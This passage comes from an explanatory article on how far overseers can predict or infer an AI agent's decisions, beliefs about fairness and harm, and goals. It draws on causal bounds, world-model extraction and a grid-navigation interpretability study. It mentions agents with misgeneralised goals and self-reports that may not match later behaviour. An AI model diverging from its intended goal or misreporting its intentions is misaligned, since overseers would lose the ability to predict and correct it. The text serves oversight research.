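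In a case like this one, where the treatments do not affect blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about each patient, observers can rule out A exactly when

P(high pressure and B helps) − P(high pressure and A helps) > 1 − P(high pressure).

The left side is B's advantage among the patients whose response to high blood pressure appears in the data. The right side is the most that all the other patients could reduce that advantage. In the example, the left side is 0.2, which is less than the right side, 0.6. But suppose 80% of patients had high blood pressure, and B helped 90% of them while A helped 50%. The left side would be 0.32, which is more than the right side, 0.2, so observers could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

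The original theorem also covers agents that see other facts about the patient and have more than two options. Bellot and colleagues prove that its condition is exact. Whenever the condition fails, there are two models that fit all the data but disagree about which decision is better.

In the simple case, the condition cannot hold if half or fewer of the original patients had high blood pressure. An agent is therefore hardest to predict when something rare in training becomes common, which may be when overseers most want a prediction. But a partial prediction can still be useful. If an agent has ten options and one is dangerous, overseers may only need to rule out that one.

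### Which assumptions help

Bellot and colleagues also worked out the medical example under other assumptions. The closer the bounds are to −1, the less observers know.

| Situation | Lower bound, B's advantage over A | Lower bound, A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| Second drug keeps blood pressure high | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Same, but the AI's beliefs are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Same as the first, but the AI has its own idea of health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
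| Older patients, 90% with high blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| Unspecified change to blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total. The researchers estimated the bounds by sampling possible beliefs. In the third row, the AI has learned a slightly different goal from the intended one. When a patient is healthy by the official measure, the AI also classes the patient as healthy at least 90% of the time. If observers knew nothing about how the two goals were related, both bounds would be −1.

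In the fourth row, observers know that high blood pressure is more common among the new patients, but not why. The bounds in this row apply to patients with high blood pressure, and they are cautious, so the AI may be more predictable than the bounds imply. In the last row, the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers cannot rule out any decision in this case, whatever the AI did in training.

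Data from more environments can tighten the bounds. If the AI had learned from a trial in which some patients took the second drug, and its beliefs matched the results, observers could look up which treatment worked better.

Knowledge of causes also helps. Suppose patients' fitness fully explained why naturally high blood pressure tended to go with good or bad results. Observers could then use data on patients with naturally high blood pressure to predict how equally fit patients would respond if a drug raised their blood pressure. But the AI would also have to know this about fitness, because observers are trying to predict its decision, not the best treatment.

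The bounds may also be unreliable when an AI's actions affect what it faces next, as a robot's do. And they assume that the AI maximises an expected benefit, so they would not apply to one trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever the benefit.

### What the agent believes about fairness and harm

Overseers might also want to know whether an agent considers its own decisions fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues use a definition under which an agent considers a decision fair if it believes the expected result would have been the same had the people affected belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender.

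Suppose a decision turns out well for 60% of people in one group. The agent might believe that if they had belonged to the other group, it would have turned out well for none of them, or for all of them. Observers could not tell which from its behaviour. The range of beliefs consistent with its behaviour always includes perfect fairness, so observers can never prove that the agent considers its decision unfair. The range is also always too wide for them to show that the agent considers its decision even close to fair.

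Observers can learn a little more with a different definition, based on whether belonging to a group makes a difference when everything else about a person stays the same. They can use the agent's behaviour to rule out some of the beliefs it might have about that.

It also sets some limits on beliefs about harm. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can use an agent's behaviour to put its view of harm within a range, although their introduction says that observers cannot infer this view from behaviour. Harm again means leaving somebody worse off than a default action would have. If a default treatment helps 50% of patients and the AI's choice helps 70%, the AI could believe that its choice harms nobody, or that it harms up to 30% of patients, all of whom would have recovered with the default. If its choice helped only 30%, it would have to believe that it harmed between 20% and 50%.

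### How the two results fit together

The necessity theorem is compatible with the limits on prediction because it covers a fixed environment, and the limits apply when the environment changes. The extraction procedure could not tell the two medical models apart, because it would recover the same probabilities from both: A helps 40% of patients, B helps 60%, and 40% have high blood pressure. These probabilities would be a perfectly accurate model of the training environment, but overseers could not use them to predict what the AI would do for patients on the second drug.

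The result would be different if giving the second drug were one of the AI's own actions. To be competent at goals involving the drug, the AI would have to know how well each treatment worked with it, and we could extract that knowledge from its choices between goals. Extraction therefore has trouble with changes the AI doesn't make itself, such as another doctor's prescription. The earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers such changes, but only for an agent that can already adapt to them.

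Bellot and colleagues believe their results help justify designing or inferring world models to make AI systems safe and predictable. The medical example supports this. If overseers knew that the AI had model 2, they would know that, among patients on the second drug, it expected A to help 80% and B to help 40%, and they could predict that it would choose A.

To predict what an AI will do, overseers would need the causal model that guides its decisions, which extraction does not provide. Developers could build an explicit causal model into the AI, which would help if the AI used that model to choose its actions. Overseers would still have to work out the AI's goals.

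### Evidence beyond ordinary behaviour

Overseers can learn more by testing the agent in altered environments. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for AI systems, recommends creating variants of an environment to find out what causes a system's behaviour. Overseers could also tell an agent that a change had happened and see how its decisions shifted, as in the proof by Richens and Everitt. That proof allows unlimited exact queries. Levine's open problems include how many experiments overseers would need if the agent acted partly at random and each experiment showed them only one action.

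Overseers could ask the agent what it would do, but as Bellot and colleagues note, its answer might not match its later behaviour. Overseers could also look inside the agent. Levine explains why this might be necessary. Two networks that do equally well in training can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, because training may have found a different algorithm for each.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's internal beliefs help to explain its actions. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to find its way to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of each grid from its activations. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually put the model and the goal near the right places.

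On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches may be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Across all the model's moves, the reconstructed map fit slightly worse than the real grid, with about 83% of moves optimal on the map compared with 87% on the grid. The researchers suggest that this is partly because they reduced the model's uncertain beliefs to a single best guess about each position.

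The experiment doesn't show that these beliefs caused the moves. Editing the model's activations in one layer did not change its choices. They changed only when the researchers edited all the layers at once, at particular points in the text. The evidence is much weaker than in the Sokoban study, where edits to a single layer usually redirected the agent.

Arghal and colleagues also found that the assigned goal did not fully explain what the model did. They added a useless key, and the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. When two routes were equally short and one passed the key, the model picked it up 67% of the time. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An overseer who had a perfect map but knew only the assigned goal would have had no reason to expect the model to prefer either route.
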